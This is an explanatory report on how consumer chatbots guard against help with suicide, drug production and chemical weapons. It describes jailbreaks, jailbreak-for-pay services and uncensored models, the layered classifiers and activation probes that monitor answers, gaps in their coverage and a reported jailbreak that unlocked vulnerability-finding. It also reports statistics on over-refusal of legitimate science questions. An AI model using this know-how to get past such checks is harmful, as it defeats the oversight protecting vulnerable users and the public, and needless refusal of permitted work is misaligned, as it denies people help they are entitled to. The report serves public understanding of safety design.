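# Chatbot safeguards on suicide, drug production and chemical weapons, and the effect of jailbreak-for-pay access

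## What must a chatbot refuse, and what is jailbreak-for-pay?

A consumer chatbot is a conversational AI product open to the public, free or by subscription, such as OpenAI's ChatGPT or Anthropic's Claude. These chatbots answer questions on almost any subject, but their makers try to stop them from helping with a short list of dangerous things, including making chemical weapons, producing illegal drugs and finding a method of suicide.

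A *safeguard* is any measure that makes a chatbot less likely to give harmful help, such as training the underlying AI model to decline certain requests or banning a user's account. A *refusal* is a response in which a chatbot declines all or part of a request. A *jailbreak* is an input that gets a model to give help its safeguards should have stopped. In *jailbreak-for-pay*, a third party sells access to a chatbot whose safeguards someone has bypassed or removed.

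Chatbot companies publish rules on what their customers may do. OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), in the version that took effect on November 20, 2026, forbid customers to use its services to promote or facilitate suicide, to develop or procure weapons (including chemical ones), or for "illicit activities, goods, or services". The last category covers drug production, which is not listed separately. The rules also forbid "circumventing our safeguards", so a customer who jailbreaks ChatGPT breaks them even if the answer is harmless. Someone who means harm can ignore the rules, and the outcome then depends on how the chatbot responds to the request.

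### Three kinds of dangerous request

Someone who asks a chatbot for a suicide method is usually the person in danger. According to WHO's *Mental Health, Brain Health and Substance Use*, more than 720,000 people die by suicide every year, and for each adult who dies there may be more than 20 others who make an attempt. There are effective ways to prevent suicide, so providers want a chatbot to do more than refuse. In *Our commitment to community safety*, OpenAI says it aims to avoid helping with the harmful act while also calming the situation and guiding the person to support. Suicide-prevention specialists have guidance, called *safe messaging*, on how to discuss suicide without increasing the risk. Readers in distress can reach a trained person by phone, text or chat through the 988 Lifeline in the US and Canada or Samaritans in the UK, and the online directory Find a Helpline lists services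 elsewhere. The emergency number for immediate danger is 911 in the US and Canada and 112 in much of Europe.

Drug production endangers other people as well as the maker. UN News' *Global drug use reaches record high as increasingly potent synthetic drugs spread* (2026) reports that an estimated 331 million people used drugs in 2024, or 6.2% of the world's population aged 15 to 64. Health Policy Watch's *Half a million dead, one in twelve treated* puts deaths from drug use in 2023 at nearly half a million. One producer can supply many buyers, who may not know what they are taking or how strong it is. Traffickers are also turning from heroin, which is made from poppies, to synthetic opioids, some of them more potent than fentanyl. This shift makes chemical knowledge more valuable, and a chatbot could plausibly supply it. But refusing to explain a synthesis could prevent at most some of these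 deaths, because others result from infectious disease and untreated addiction.

With chemical weapons, the victims are mostly strangers to the person asking, and one successful attack can hurt thousands of them. In 1995 the Japanese doomsday cult Aum Shinrikyo released the nerve gas sarin on the Tokyo subway, killing 14 people and injuring more than 6,000, as Jiji Press reported in *Tokyo Sarin Attack Victims Remembered on 31st Anniversary*. Chemical weapons have harmed more people in war. *Chemical Weapons*, a page by the UN's disarmament office (UNODA), puts deaths from gas in the First World War at nearly 100,000 and all casualties since then at more than a million. But armies do not need a consumer chatbot, so the Tokyo attack is the more relevant precedent because a private group carried it out.

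These totals show the size of each problem but not how much chatbots add to it. The usual term for that addition is *uplift*, which means how much more a person can do with a chatbot than with other sources alone. A chatbot gives little uplift when it repeats a library book, however alarming the answer looks, but it may give a good deal when it corrects a beginner's mistakes.

Published figures suggest that conversations about suicide are far more common than requests about weapons. In *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of the people who use ChatGPT in a given week have conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. The nearest figure for weapons is that hundreds of users asked ChatGPT how to build biological weapons or make poisons over roughly a year, according to The Decoder's *Hundreds asked ChatGPT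 for poison and bioweapon recipes*, a summary of a Wall Street Journal report.

Both figures are imperfect measures of dangerous requests. OpenAI counted signs of suicidal intent, which many people show without ever asking about a method, while the Journal's figure covers biology and poisons and can include only the cases that somebody noticed. OpenAI gave no estimate for drug requests alongside its figures on suicide. The company also warns that its suicide estimate is uncertain because rare cases are hard to count. If its detection system wrongly flagged one in every thousand users who had shown no sign of suicidal intent, it would produce about 1,000 false alarms per million users, two thirds of the estimate. Even an error of that size would leave a wide gap between OpenAI's figure of 1,500 per million users in a week and the Journal's figure of some hundreds across all users in a year.

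People also have good reasons to ask about all three subjects. Chemists need to know which combinations are toxic so they can avoid them. A doctor treating an overdose needs to know what the drug does, and a novelist may want a believable poisoner. Worried relatives and friends ask about unfamiliar pills or what someone's remarks might mean. The drug market makes such questions more likely. The UN Office on Drugs and Crime's *World Drug Report 2026* lists 755 new psychoactive substances on the market in 2024, including 118 that authorities had identified for the first time. Chloé Carpentier, the report's lead researcher, told UN News that "first responders don't know what they are responding to". Since only one in 12 people with drug use disorders is in treatment, many who have a medical question about drugs may have no clinician to ask.

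Turning such people away is an *over-refusal*, which means refusing a harmless or legitimate request. OpenAI's executives reportedly told staff that the models should not refuse too often, for fear of blocking health researchers, according to The Decoder.

The three subjects differ in how easily a chatbot can tell the askers apart. In chemistry, the level of detail they need often distinguishes them. A novelist needs a convincing scene but not a working procedure, so the chatbot can help with the scene and decline the procedure. This works less well for a chemist, whose legitimate question can be just as technical as a dangerous one. With suicide, a toxicologist and someone in crisis may ask the same factual question in the same words. Anthropic's *Protecting the well-being of our users* describes sorting test requests on suicide and self-harm into clearly concerning ones, benign ones such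 as questions about prevention research, and ambiguous ones, which include fiction, research and indirect expressions of distress. Sometimes only the rest of the conversation reveals the asker's intent. OpenAI has been working on ways to recognise risk that becomes clear over several messages. So far it has applied them to self-harm and harm to others, and it may later explore similar methods for biology.

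### How a request reaches the model and comes back

A chatbot uses several pieces of software, which the user doesn't see, to turn a message into a reply. Different pieces contain different safeguards.

The product (the app or website) sends the user's message to the model along with the earlier conversation and a *system prompt*, a set of standing instructions written by the company. Anthropic's system prompt for the Claude website includes guidance on handling sensitive conversations. A *classifier*, a separate model that flags or blocks dangerous prompts or answers, may check the incoming message. The product may also choose which model gets the request. OpenAI's *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* describes a router that chooses between quick chat models and "reasoning" models, which work through a problem before answering. OpenAI found that reasoning models follow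 safety guidelines more consistently, and it planned to send them conversations with signs of acute distress, whichever model the user had selected.

The model then responds, and its training largely determines whether it helps, refuses or does something in between. Companies train models partly by rewarding the responses they want. Anthropic decides which responses to reward based on feedback from people and its own idea of how Claude should behave.

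A classifier may check the model's answer on its way to the user, and the product may add material the model did not write. Anthropic runs a classifier for suicide and self-harm on the Claude website. When it flags a conversation, a banner appears alongside the answer with crisis resources from a network of helplines in more than 170 countries. The company can also act after the conversation ends. OpenAI, for example, revokes the access of people it detects trying to use its tools to plan violence.

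Training is the only one of these safeguards that is part of the model itself. The others belong to the product or the company behind it, so they don't come with the model when someone reaches it another way. One way is the *API*, the paid interface that other software uses to send requests to a model. An outside developer then builds the product, writes the system prompt, and decides whether to include anything like a crisis banner. The provider still runs the model, so it can check the traffic and close the account.

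The other route does not involve a provider. An *open-weight model* is a model whose files anyone can download, run and alter. A person who runs one on their own computer has no account for anyone to ban, and can also retrain the model. An *uncensored model* is an open-weight model that someone has altered or trained so that it rarely refuses. *Consiglieres in the Shadow* (Lin, Li and colleagues, 2025) mapped 17,104 models on Hugging Face, a large website for sharing AI models, and identified 11,598 of them as uncensored. That proportion does not apply to the whole site, which hosted more than 700,000 models by June 2024, because the researchers built their map outwards from models and datasets they already knew about. They also used a wider definition that includes any model without proper safeguards. One model in their count, with over 19 million downloads, is a general-purpose release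 that never had any moderation built in. The number of models deliberately stripped of safeguards must therefore be smaller than 11,598, but they are clearly plentiful and easy to get.

### Five meanings of paid access

People pay for chatbots in several ways, and most of them involve no jailbreak.

| What the customer pays for | Who sells it | What becomes of the safeguards | Is it jailbreak-for-pay? |
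|---|---|---|---|
| The provider's own subscription | The provider | The rules for free users still apply | No |
| Paid API use | The provider | The same rules apply, but a developer builds the product | No |
| Vetted access | The provider | The provider relaxes some restrictions for a customer it has checked | No |
| A resold or stolen account | A third party | They stay in place unless someone bypasses them | Only if someone has bypassed them |
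| A service sold as having no safeguards | A third party | Gone, if the advertising is true | Yes, if the advertising is true |

ChatGPT's consumer plans are Free, Go, Plus and Pro (OpenAI, *How ChatGPT adoption broadened in early 2026*, 2026). Since October 2025, OpenAI has had a single set of usage policies for all its products, so Pro subscribers and developers who pay for the API have no more right to instructions for making a drug than Free users do.

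*Vetted access* means fewer restrictions for users whose identity and purpose the provider has checked. OpenAI grants exceptions to some of its rules case by case, based on the partner, the proposed use and its safeguards, and each exception covers only that partner and that use. Unlike in jailbreak-for-pay, the provider knows who the customer is and has agreed to the arrangement. The two can look much alike from outside, since in both a customer may pay and get a model that refuses less.

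Only some resale of chatbot access counts as jailbreak-for-pay. OpenAI requires prior approval for any service that gives third parties direct access to its models, so an unapproved reseller is breaking its rules. But a buyer who logs in to a resold account still gets the ordinary chatbot with its usual safeguards, and may only have wanted a lower price. The sale becomes jailbreak-for-pay when the account comes with a working jailbreak. Selling a stolen account with vetted access also counts, although nobody has tampered with the model or tricked it, because the check on identity and purpose is itself a safeguard and the buyer has bypassed it.

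The remaining services are those that third parties sell and advertise as having no safeguards. Some sellers run an uncensored model on their own machines, and others pass the customer's requests to a mainstream model with a jailbreak attached. Lin and colleagues found 52 web applications that ran on uncensored models, and 32 listings related to such models on three underground forums. Someone who downloads the same uncensored model for free and runs it at home is outside the definition, because nobody has sold anything. A customer who pays for access to that model is paying mainly for convenience. The definition applies whatever the buyer's purpose, so it covers both a criminal and a novelist who subscribes because other chatbots refuse to write violent scenes.

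Most of the trade that researchers have documented serves purposes other than suicide, drug production or chemical weapons. Lin and colleagues analyzed only the uses that the applications they found openly supported, which were sexual role-play, sexual storytelling, hacking and writing malicious code. They noted that people could use uncensored models for other prohibited activities, but they did not study sales for these three purposes. The effect of sold access on these harms is therefore largely inferred from how the underlying models respond to requests.

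## How do chatbots block requests for chemical weapons and drugs?

Providers use several layers of safeguards to keep consumer chatbots from explaining how to make nerve agents or illegal drugs, so a request that gets past one layer may still be blocked by the next. In rough order, the layers are written rules, model training, classifiers on prompts and answers, a switch to a less capable model, monitoring across conversations, and account suspension. OpenAI and Anthropic described these layers in some detail between June and November 2026, mainly in documents about OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and 5.1.

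### Written rules and training

A usage policy lists the conduct for which a provider may close a customer's account. The provider's engineers also use it to decide what to train the model not to do, but the policy itself cannot block a message. Unlike OpenAI's policy, Anthropic's *Usage Policy* specifically mentions drugs. It forbids customers to "illegally produce, acquire, sell, or distribute controlled or regulated substances". The word "illegally" exempts licensed drug companies, which make controlled substances lawfully.

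The rules have more effect through training. *Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models* (2024) explains that developers often remove material relevant to forbidden requests from a model's training data, then train the model further to refuse such requests. OpenAI reported that it had trained GPT-4 to refuse "direct requests for illicit advice". Many developers teach models to refuse by rewarding answers that people rate highly, a method called reinforcement learning from human feedback. Meta listed criminal activity among the risks it wanted this method to reduce in its Llama 2 model.

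A trained model responds to the whole conversation and can do more than comply or refuse. OpenAI scores its models on *safe completion*, meaning that the response stays within policy, whether or not the model refuses. An answer about what nerve agents do to the body or why treaties ban them could presumably count as safe, but a working procedure for making them could not.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) gives results for the model with its other safeguards switched off. On the most severe biology prompts, Astra scored 0.998 out of 1 for safe responses, against 0.943 for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. On *dual-use* prompts, which have both harmful and legitimate applications, the score rose from 0.911 to 0.970. But the share of benign prompts that the model refused also doubled, from 1.1% to 2.2%.

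OpenAI also tried a fixed set of jailbreak prompts on each model. GPT-5.6 Sol withstood 10.3% of those requesting help with severe biological harm, and Astra withstood 98.2%. GPT-5.6 Sol's score is low partly because OpenAI's attack programs had designed the prompts to beat earlier models. Astra's score is more informative because half the prompts came from an attack program that OpenAI had kept out of Astra's training. The test covered biology, violence and hacking, so it is only indirect evidence about chemical weapons and even weaker evidence about drugs.

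For its *System Card* (2026) on Fable 5.1, Anthropic tested the model with clearly harmful requests in seven languages and 16 policy areas, including illegal substances. Through the API, the model gave a harmless response 94.67% of the time without a system prompt and 99.53% of the time with the system prompt from the Claude website. The system prompt cut failures from about one request in 19 to about one in 210.

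The bare model did almost two percentage points worse than its predecessor, Claude Opus 5, and most of that gap came from illegal substances. It typically refused the explicit request but then gave related practical details. In one case, it declined to give a dose for injection, then gave specifics on how to make an injection safer. Anthropic grades this test strictly, and many of the answers it marked as failures discouraged drug use. Some would probably look like ordinary harm-reduction advice to a drug worker. Drugs are hard for this layer because advice that keeps a user alive can overlap with the operational detail that the provider wants to withhold.

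### Classifiers on prompts and answers

A jailbreak that works on the chatbot must also get past the classifiers, which are trained separately. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes an influential design by Anthropic researchers. The "constitution" is a written list of harmful and permissible kinds of content. The researchers used it to generate many artificial prompts and answers, then trained the classifiers on these and a large pool of harmless material. If a new threat appears, the company can edit the list, generate new examples and retrain the classifiers.

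The original system used one classifier to check the incoming prompt and another to check the answer as the model wrote it, so that a dangerous answer could be stopped partway through. The prompt classifier also looked for attempts to get around the answer classifier. In automated tests, the system blocked more than 95% of jailbreak attempts, compared with 14% for the same model without classifiers. It raised refusals on real traffic by 0.38 percentage points and increased the computation needed for each answer by 23.7%.

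Those figures are now out of date. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) describes a successor that checks each answer together with the conversation that led to it, because an answer can look harmless by itself. A first check, which takes little computation, covers all traffic, and only the exchanges it flags go on to a more intensive one. The system also uses *probes*, small classifiers that check the model's internal activations, the numbers it computes to produce each word. Probes add very little computation because the model has to compute those numbers anyway. The researchers reported a refusal rate of 0.05% on real traffic, using about one fortieth of the computation needed by a single classifier that checks every exchange in full.

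OpenAI uses a similar arrangement. A fast classifier scans every conversation with Astra for content related to biology, chemistry or hacking. A second model reasons about where any flagged answer falls in a list of threats and blocks it if the risk is high. For higher-risk uses, another system monitors Astra's activations. If they suggest that a harmful passage is coming, the system pauses the text on the user's screen while a separate check runs, then either blocks the answer or lets it resume. The blocking goes beyond what Astra's training covers and includes help that would make dual-use laboratory work easier, such as scaling up a restricted process.

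SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies biological risks, tested how well the combination works by trying harmful and benign requests on a version of Astra with its safeguards in place. Astra refused 82.9% of the requests that SecureBio thought it should refuse, up from 66.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol. It allowed 95.3% of the benign ones, down from 99%. OpenAI's own test gave a better result, but it used different questions. The answers to the roughly one in six harmful requests that got through may not all have been dangerous, since SecureBio had noted when testing the earlier model that such answers varied a good deal in risk.

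### Switching to a less capable model

Most classifiers block an answer outright. The classifiers on Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released in June 2026, instead sent high-risk requests to Claude Opus 4.8, an older and weaker model. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) explained that Opus 4.8 lacked the reasoning ability to complete those requests. The system notified users of each switch. According to Anthropic, more than 95% of Fable sessions involved no switch.

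Routing of this kind depends on the same classifiers, so it repeats their mistakes, but those mistakes do less harm because a student whose homework question is wrongly flagged still gets an answer from a capable model. For a dangerous request, the protection depends on the weaker model's limited capabilities and its own safeguards. The weaker model also changes over time. By August, flagged biology requests were going to Opus 5, a newer model that Anthropic still considered much less capable than Fable 5 in biology.

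OpenAI's closest equivalent keeps the same model but makes its refusals stricter. In high-risk situations, OpenAI can switch on a second refusal boundary in Astra that covers a wider range of dual-use prompts.

### Monitoring and suspension

Some risks are visible only over many messages. Building a chemical weapon takes many steps, and OpenAI expects that someone attempting it would need repeated help with their specific problems. The company therefore worries less about a single bad answer getting past its safeguards than about persistent probing, which it tries to make slow and frustrating through refusals, blocks and bans.

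A provider can review a series of requests only if it has kept them. With Fable 5, Anthropic introduced a rule that it would keep all traffic on its most capable models for 30 days, including traffic from business customers, many of whom dislike the idea. Anthropic said it would use the data only for safety, such as finding attacks that run across many requests, and would log every time an employee looked at it. It has since loosened the rule. *Made with Fable 5.1* describes a system in which businesses will store the data on their own cloud infrastructure. Until that system is ready, eligible customers may use the model with no retention. This safeguard is presumably weaker for those customers, because a later investigation would have little to examine.

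OpenAI says that an account that passes a risk threshold for biology or chemistry may get a deeper automated review and sometimes a manual one. OpenAI can then add monitoring, move the account to stricter blocking, cut off only the most advanced biology features, invite the user to apply for vetted access, or, as a last option, suspend the account. A business that serves many people through the API can attach an identifier to each person's traffic, so that OpenAI can act against one user without cutting off the whole application.

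OpenAI calls account enforcement "a coarse tool" and says it may catch people doing valuable work. Users can appeal. Anthropic's penalties now start with a warning, according to ConductAtlas' *Anthropic API Usage Policy*, a page that tracks changes to the policy. It dates the latest change to November 12, 2026. Bans may also fail to stop misuse, because a banned user could return under another name or switch to a provider unaware of the ban.

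### Do the strongest classifiers cover drugs?

OpenAI's two-stage monitor was probably not designed to block requests about making illegal drugs. OpenAI built the monitor for areas where it thinks its models could contribute to severe harm, and the published descriptions mention pathogens, toxins and hacking but not illegal drugs. Drug production is also missing from the main risk categories in OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which are cybersecurity, harmful manipulation, loss of control, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats.

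Anthropic applies its real-time chemical and biological classifiers because its models may have reached a threshold called CB-1. A model at this level could significantly help people with basic technical training to make or obtain, and then use, weapons with the potential for catastrophic damage. The system card covers illegal substances in a different section, where Anthropic tested the model without its production classifiers.

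Neither company says outright that its strongest classifiers ignore drugs, and a classifier that looks for chemistry may well flag a question about making a drug. At launch, Fable 5 sent most biology and chemistry requests to Opus 4.8, so it probably sent many drug questions there too. But these accidental flags are poor protection, because the company will try to remove them as it makes the classifier more precise. Someone who asks how to make a common illegal drug will most likely face the model's trained refusal, the system prompt and perhaps a ban.

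The companies' choice reflects the size of the worst single event rather than yearly deaths, which are far higher for drugs. Even specialists are unsure how much a chatbot would add to a chemical attack. Anthropic had three chemistry experts work with a version of its latest model that had no safeguards. Two rated its help as comparable to that of a knowledgeable specialist. The third gave it a zero, meaning it offered nothing useful beyond textbooks and simple web searches.

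### Why most flagged messages are harmless

Dangerous requests are so rare that even an excellent classifier will mostly flag innocent people. In an invented example, a chatbot receives 100 million messages, of which 100 are dangerous. The classifier catches 95 of these and wrongly flags 0.1% of the harmless messages. A second, slower check reviews everything flagged. It keeps the flag on 95% of the dangerous messages and removes it from 99% of the harmless ones.

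| Stage | Dangerous messages | Harmless messages | Dangerous share |
|---|---|---|---|
| All messages | 100 | 99,999,900 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| Flagged by the classifier | 95 | About 100,000 | About 1 in 1,050 |
| Still flagged after the second check | About 90 | About 1,000 | About 1 in 12 |

An error rate of 0.1% across almost 100 million harmless messages produces about 100,000 false alarms. If the provider suspended an account for every flag at the first stage, it would punish about a thousand innocent people for each dangerous one. If it blocked the answers instead, it would wrongly refuse about 100,000 harmless requests. The real rates are of similar magnitude. On 100 million messages, the 0.38 percentage-point increase from Anthropic's first system would mean 380,000 extra refusals, and the successor's 0.05% would mean 50,000.

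The second check removes most of the false alarms, which is the main reason for working in stages (the other is cost). But it also lets a few more dangerous messages through, so ten of the original 100 now get past the classifiers instead of five.

Other layers have to deal with those ten. Suppose the model itself refuses 95% of dangerous requests. If its failures are unrelated to the classifiers' failures, the original 100 messages produce only about 0.5 harmful answers on average. But if every message that gets past the model also gets past the classifiers, they produce five. OpenAI trains Astra's refusals separately from its classifiers to make it less likely that both fail on the same message.

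Someone who needs several dangerous answers is also more likely to be blocked at least once. If each of five answers has a 10% chance of getting past the classifiers, the chance of getting all five without a block is one in 100,000. This assumes that the attempts are independent. A *universal jailbreak*, which works across many different forbidden requests, breaks that assumption because the same person can reuse it. Providers therefore treat universal jailbreaks as much more serious than tricks that unlock a single answer. Both companies expect that some will always exist, and they aim to make them hard to find and to notice quickly when somebody uses one.

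### Over-refusal of scientific questions

False alarms mostly affect scientists and doctors, because their work resembles what the classifier is designed to detect.

Anthropic openly accepted this tradeoff when it launched Fable 5. Its earlier classifiers had covered only a narrow set of questions about biological weapons. Fable 5 was better at real laboratory tasks, and the company no longer trusted such narrow coverage, so it released the model with almost all biology queries blocked. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains that the alternative was to delay the whole model for weeks or months while researchers refined the classifier. That delay would have affected every user, including the great majority who never ask about biology.

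Even a well-tuned filter would have difficulty because legitimate research can resemble dangerous work. Anthropic gives the example of captopril, a drug for high blood pressure. To develop it, scientists isolated the components of a snake venom that make blood pressure crash. A chatbot helping with that research would have been helping to isolate a toxin. People who mean harm can present a dangerous task as ordinary research, so a scientist's explanation of the purpose cannot establish that a request is safe.

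In August 2026 Anthropic narrowed the classifier by rewriting the constitution to describe permissible uses in much more detail, consulting experts inside and outside the company, and retraining the classifier on new examples. In the company's tests, about 85% fewer biology requests went to the weaker model. People asking about symptoms, lab results or schoolwork benefited most. Toxicology, virology and molecular design remained restricted, and Anthropic conceded that Fable 5 was not yet usable for professional biology research or drug development. Fable 5.1 kept that restriction in September, with a separate route for vetted life scientists.

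The August change mostly helped people whose questions were easy to recognize as harmless. It has not yet helped those whose questions resemble weapons research, and a better classifier may not help them much unless the provider also knows who is asking.

### The suspension of Fable 5

Three days after Fable 5's release, the US government forced it offline over a reported jailbreak. The jailbreak had nothing to do with chemistry or biology, so the episode was not a failure of safeguards against weapons of mass destruction.

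Anthropic released two versions of the same model on June 9, 2026. Fable 5, the public version, had the full set of classifiers. Mythos 5 had fewer restrictions and went to a small group of organizations that defend computer systems. Before the launch, outside testers spent more than 1,000 hours looking for a universal jailbreak without finding one, although the UK's AI Security Institute made progress toward one in a short initial test.

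At 5:21 p.m. Eastern time on June 12, Anthropic received an export control order that barred all foreign nationals, even those inside the United States, from using either version. The company could not reliably check its users' nationality in real time, so it cut off everyone. The blogger Simon Willison (2026), in *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, recorded the cutoff with a script that sent the model a greeting every minute. The model stopped answering at 9:59 p.m. Anthropic's other models stayed online.

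The order did not explain the security concern in detail. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), published the same day, Anthropic said it understood that the government had learned of a jailbreak. The company said it had reviewed a demonstration in which the technique found a few minor software vulnerabilities that were already known. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), from June 30, added that the report of the jailbreak came from Amazon researchers, and that in one case the model had also written code showing how an attacker could exploit a flaw. Both accounts concern only software.

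Anthropic argued that the jailbreak was trivial because it gave an attacker nothing new. It tested several weaker models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, and reported that they could find the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tried could also reproduce the one exploit. Anthropic said the jailbreak had only worked on requests in the *safety margin*, its term for probably harmless requests that the classifiers block as a precaution. If the margin is wide, a jailbreak can get a borderline request past the classifier without coming close to anything dangerous.

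The argument is plausible, and comparing the model with others is the right way to test for uplift. But the argument comes from the company whose product was at stake, and the government has not explained its own reasoning in similar detail. Anthropic says that researchers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the US Department of Commerce, tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were extremely strong.

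The government lifted the controls on June 30, and Fable 5 returned the next day. By then Anthropic had trained another classifier, which blocked the reported technique in more than 99% of cases but also flagged more harmless requests during routine programming. Anthropic also began working with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others on a common scale for the severity of jailbreaks. The draft scale rates a jailbreak by how much it adds to what people can already do, how many different tasks it unlocks, how much effort it takes to turn into an attack, and how easy it is to find. If Anthropic's tests are right, the Amazon technique would score low on at least the first measure.

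The dispute offers little evidence about how well Fable 5 withholds dangerous chemical information. Anthropic's detailed published results on attempts to break the safeguards of Fable 5 and 5.1 also mostly concern hacking. Testers can safely check whether a hacking attack works by running it on an isolated computer, but they cannot check a recipe for a nerve agent that way.

With Fable 5.1 in September, Anthropic stopped blocking searches for vulnerabilities in source code but still blocked exploit development. Any user could now get much of what the disputed jailbreak had unlocked in June just by asking.

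## How do chatbots respond to questions about suicide?

Refusing to answer achieves most of what a chatbot's provider wants when a user asks how to make a nerve agent. It achieves less when someone asks about a method of suicide, because that person may still be in danger. A curt refusal may also end the conversation. The user might feel rebuffed and look for the information elsewhere, and they may not have mentioned suicide anywhere but in that chat.

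Providers want their models to withhold instructions for self-harm but keep talking to the user. OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* (2025) dates the company's use of this approach to early 2023. If someone writes that they want to hurt themselves, the model should decline to give instructions, acknowledge the person's feelings and steer them toward help.

### What safe messaging involves

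Suicide-prevention organizations developed safe messaging guidelines mainly for journalists and public campaigns, after researchers linked sensational coverage of suicides to further deaths. Writers who follow the guidelines leave out the method and the location. They don't romanticize the death, present suicide as a solution or blame it on a single cause. They say where to find help and, where possible, include accounts of people who came through a crisis. Many also write "died by suicide" because "committed" recalls when suicide was a crime.

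Unlike a newspaper, a chatbot can converse with a reader in distress, so the practice of crisis counsellors is also relevant. Counsellors ask calmly and directly whether the person is thinking about suicide, listen without arguing, find out whether the danger is immediate, and help the person reach someone who can be with them. Research has not supported the common fear that asking will plant the idea. A chatbot that changes the subject whenever suicide comes up therefore handles the conversation badly, even though it never says anything dangerous.

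Clinicians agree more on these principles than on particular replies. When OpenAI asked psychiatrists and psychologists to judge more than 1,800 model responses to serious mental health situations, including suicidal ones, the clinicians agreed with one another 71% to 77% of the time. A company that trains a model toward an ideal reply is therefore partly choosing between defensible clinical opinions.

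### From the first message to the reply

The system first has to recognize the risk. Some messages state an intention, which a classifier or the model itself can easily detect. Others only hint at it, for example by mentioning a farewell or being a burden to the family. To teach its models to recognize the risk, OpenAI writes detailed guides, which it calls taxonomies, that describe warning signs and good and bad responses to them. More than 170 clinicians helped with this work in 2025, some by writing ideal replies and others by rating the replies of different models.

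Risk can also build up over a conversation. OpenAI acknowledged in August 2025 that its safeguards were less reliable in long exchanges, because parts of the model's safety training "may degrade" as messages accumulate. A model might correctly suggest a helpline when a user first mentions suicide, but much later give an answer it should have withheld. This is a serious flaw because someone who confides in a chatbot for hours is probably more isolated than someone who asks a single question. OpenAI was also looking for ways to make the model respond appropriately when someone who had expressed suicidal intent in one chat later opened another.

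Next, the model should withhold any information about methods. It can still answer the harmless part of a request, so a student who asks about suicide rates should get the statistics. OpenAI's *Teen safety, freedom, and privacy* adds that the model should help an adult write a story in which a character dies by suicide. Classifiers also block answers that go against the model's training, with stricter settings for minors and logged-out users. Some content has still got through, usually because the classifier rated it as less severe than it was. OpenAI said it was adjusting the thresholds.

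The rest of the reply should offer support. OpenAI trains its models to respond with empathy and to refer people who express suicidal intent to a helpline or a directory of helplines, depending on the country. The model writes these referrals into its reply, and ChatGPT can also display a separate "Help is available" message, similar to the banner that Anthropic's classifier triggers on the Claude website.

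The conversation may also move to a different model. Anthropic's Fable 5 sent risky biology questions to a weaker model, but OpenAI moves people in distress to one that it expects to handle the conversation better. In September 2025, OpenAI began sending these conversations to its reasoning models, which take longer to answer. Soon afterwards, according to OpenAI's *Keeping users safe in the age of AI* (2025), it switched to GPT-5 Instant, a faster model, for the sensitive part of the conversation if the user had selected a non-reasoning model or left the choice to ChatGPT. This was meant to get help to users sooner. OpenAI had by then trained GPT-5 Instant specifically on conversations about distress, which presumably reduced the need for extra thinking time.

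ChatGPT also suggests taking a break during very long sessions. OpenAI reported in October 2026 that teenagers use ChatGPT for less than 15 minutes a day on average and that fewer than 2% of them use it for more than three hours at a stretch, according to Geo News' *OpenAI says teens use ChatGPT for under 15 minutes a day* (2026). Most teenagers therefore rarely have the very long sessions in which the safeguards are weakest, though 2% of such a large group is still many people. OpenAI also said that teenagers paused or left within five minutes in nearly half of the conversations where a break reminder appeared. This is weak evidence that the reminders work, since some of those users would have stopped anyway.

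### How many users are at risk, and how well do models answer?

In October 2025, OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of weekly ChatGPT users show explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. It based the estimate on an automated search of real conversations, using the definitions in its taxonomies. ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users at the time, so ABC7 Bay Area's *Over 1 million people talk to ChatGPT about suicide weekly* (2025) put the number at 1.2 million people. OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026) gives more than 900 million weekly users in February 2026. If the share had stayed the same, about 1.35 million people would have shown these signs each week.

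OpenAI also estimated that 0.05% of all messages contain explicit or implicit signs of suicidal thoughts or intent. The count of users includes only explicit signs, so it omits people who only hint at suicide. It is also weekly, so the share of users who have such a conversation during a year must be higher, unless the same people appear every week. But false alarms may inflate both estimates.

OpenAI used several methods to check how well its updated GPT-5 model handled conversations about suicide and self-harm.

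| What OpenAI measured | Compared with | Result for the updated GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| Estimated rate of flawed responses in real use | GPT-5 as released on August 15, 2025 | 65% lower |
| Clinicians' ratings of 630 responses in difficult conversations | GPT-4o, an older model | 52% fewer undesired answers |
| Automated grading of more than 1,000 difficult conversations | The previous GPT-5 | 91% followed the desired behavior, up from 77% |
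| A new set of difficult long conversations | No figure given | More than 95% reliability |

The 91% figure comes from conversations that OpenAI deliberately chose because they were likely to produce bad answers, and OpenAI warned that the error rates do not represent ordinary use. An answer could also fail for reasons other than a missing helpline, so the test does not support ABC7 Bay Area's report that ChatGPT fails to direct people to resources such as helplines 9% of the time. The failure rate in everyday conversations is probably well below 9%, but OpenAI's announcement gave only the 65% reduction and no starting rate. Nobody can calculate from these figures how many of the 1.2 million people received a poor answer in a given week.

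The improvement looks real, because several methods show it. On the automated test, failures fell from 23% to 9%, a drop of about 61%, which is close to the 65% that OpenAI estimated for real use. The clinicians' ratings provide some check on the automated grader. But OpenAI wrote the definitions, chose the difficult conversations and ran the comparison. A score of 91% means agreement with the company's taxonomy, and clinicians disagree about roughly one response in four on this subject.

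The meaning of the 95% figure for long conversations also depends on whether OpenAI counted whole conversations or individual replies. If it counted conversations, one in 20 contained a failure. If it counted replies and failures occur at random, a conversation with 20 replies would have about a 64% chance of containing at least one failure. The 95% can't be compared with the 91% either, because the two figures come from different sets of conversations.

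In February 2026, OpenAI said it had new evaluations that simulate extended conversations about mental health, which should be better at exposing failures that appear only after many messages. In August it began adding test results for users under 18 to its system cards, the reports that accompany new models. Those results cover subjects including self-harm and eating disorders. Anthropic's tests include benign requests, so they can also detect when a model refuses too much. The two companies' percentages would not be directly comparable, because each company writes its own test conversations and decides what counts as a good answer.

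### Estimating age

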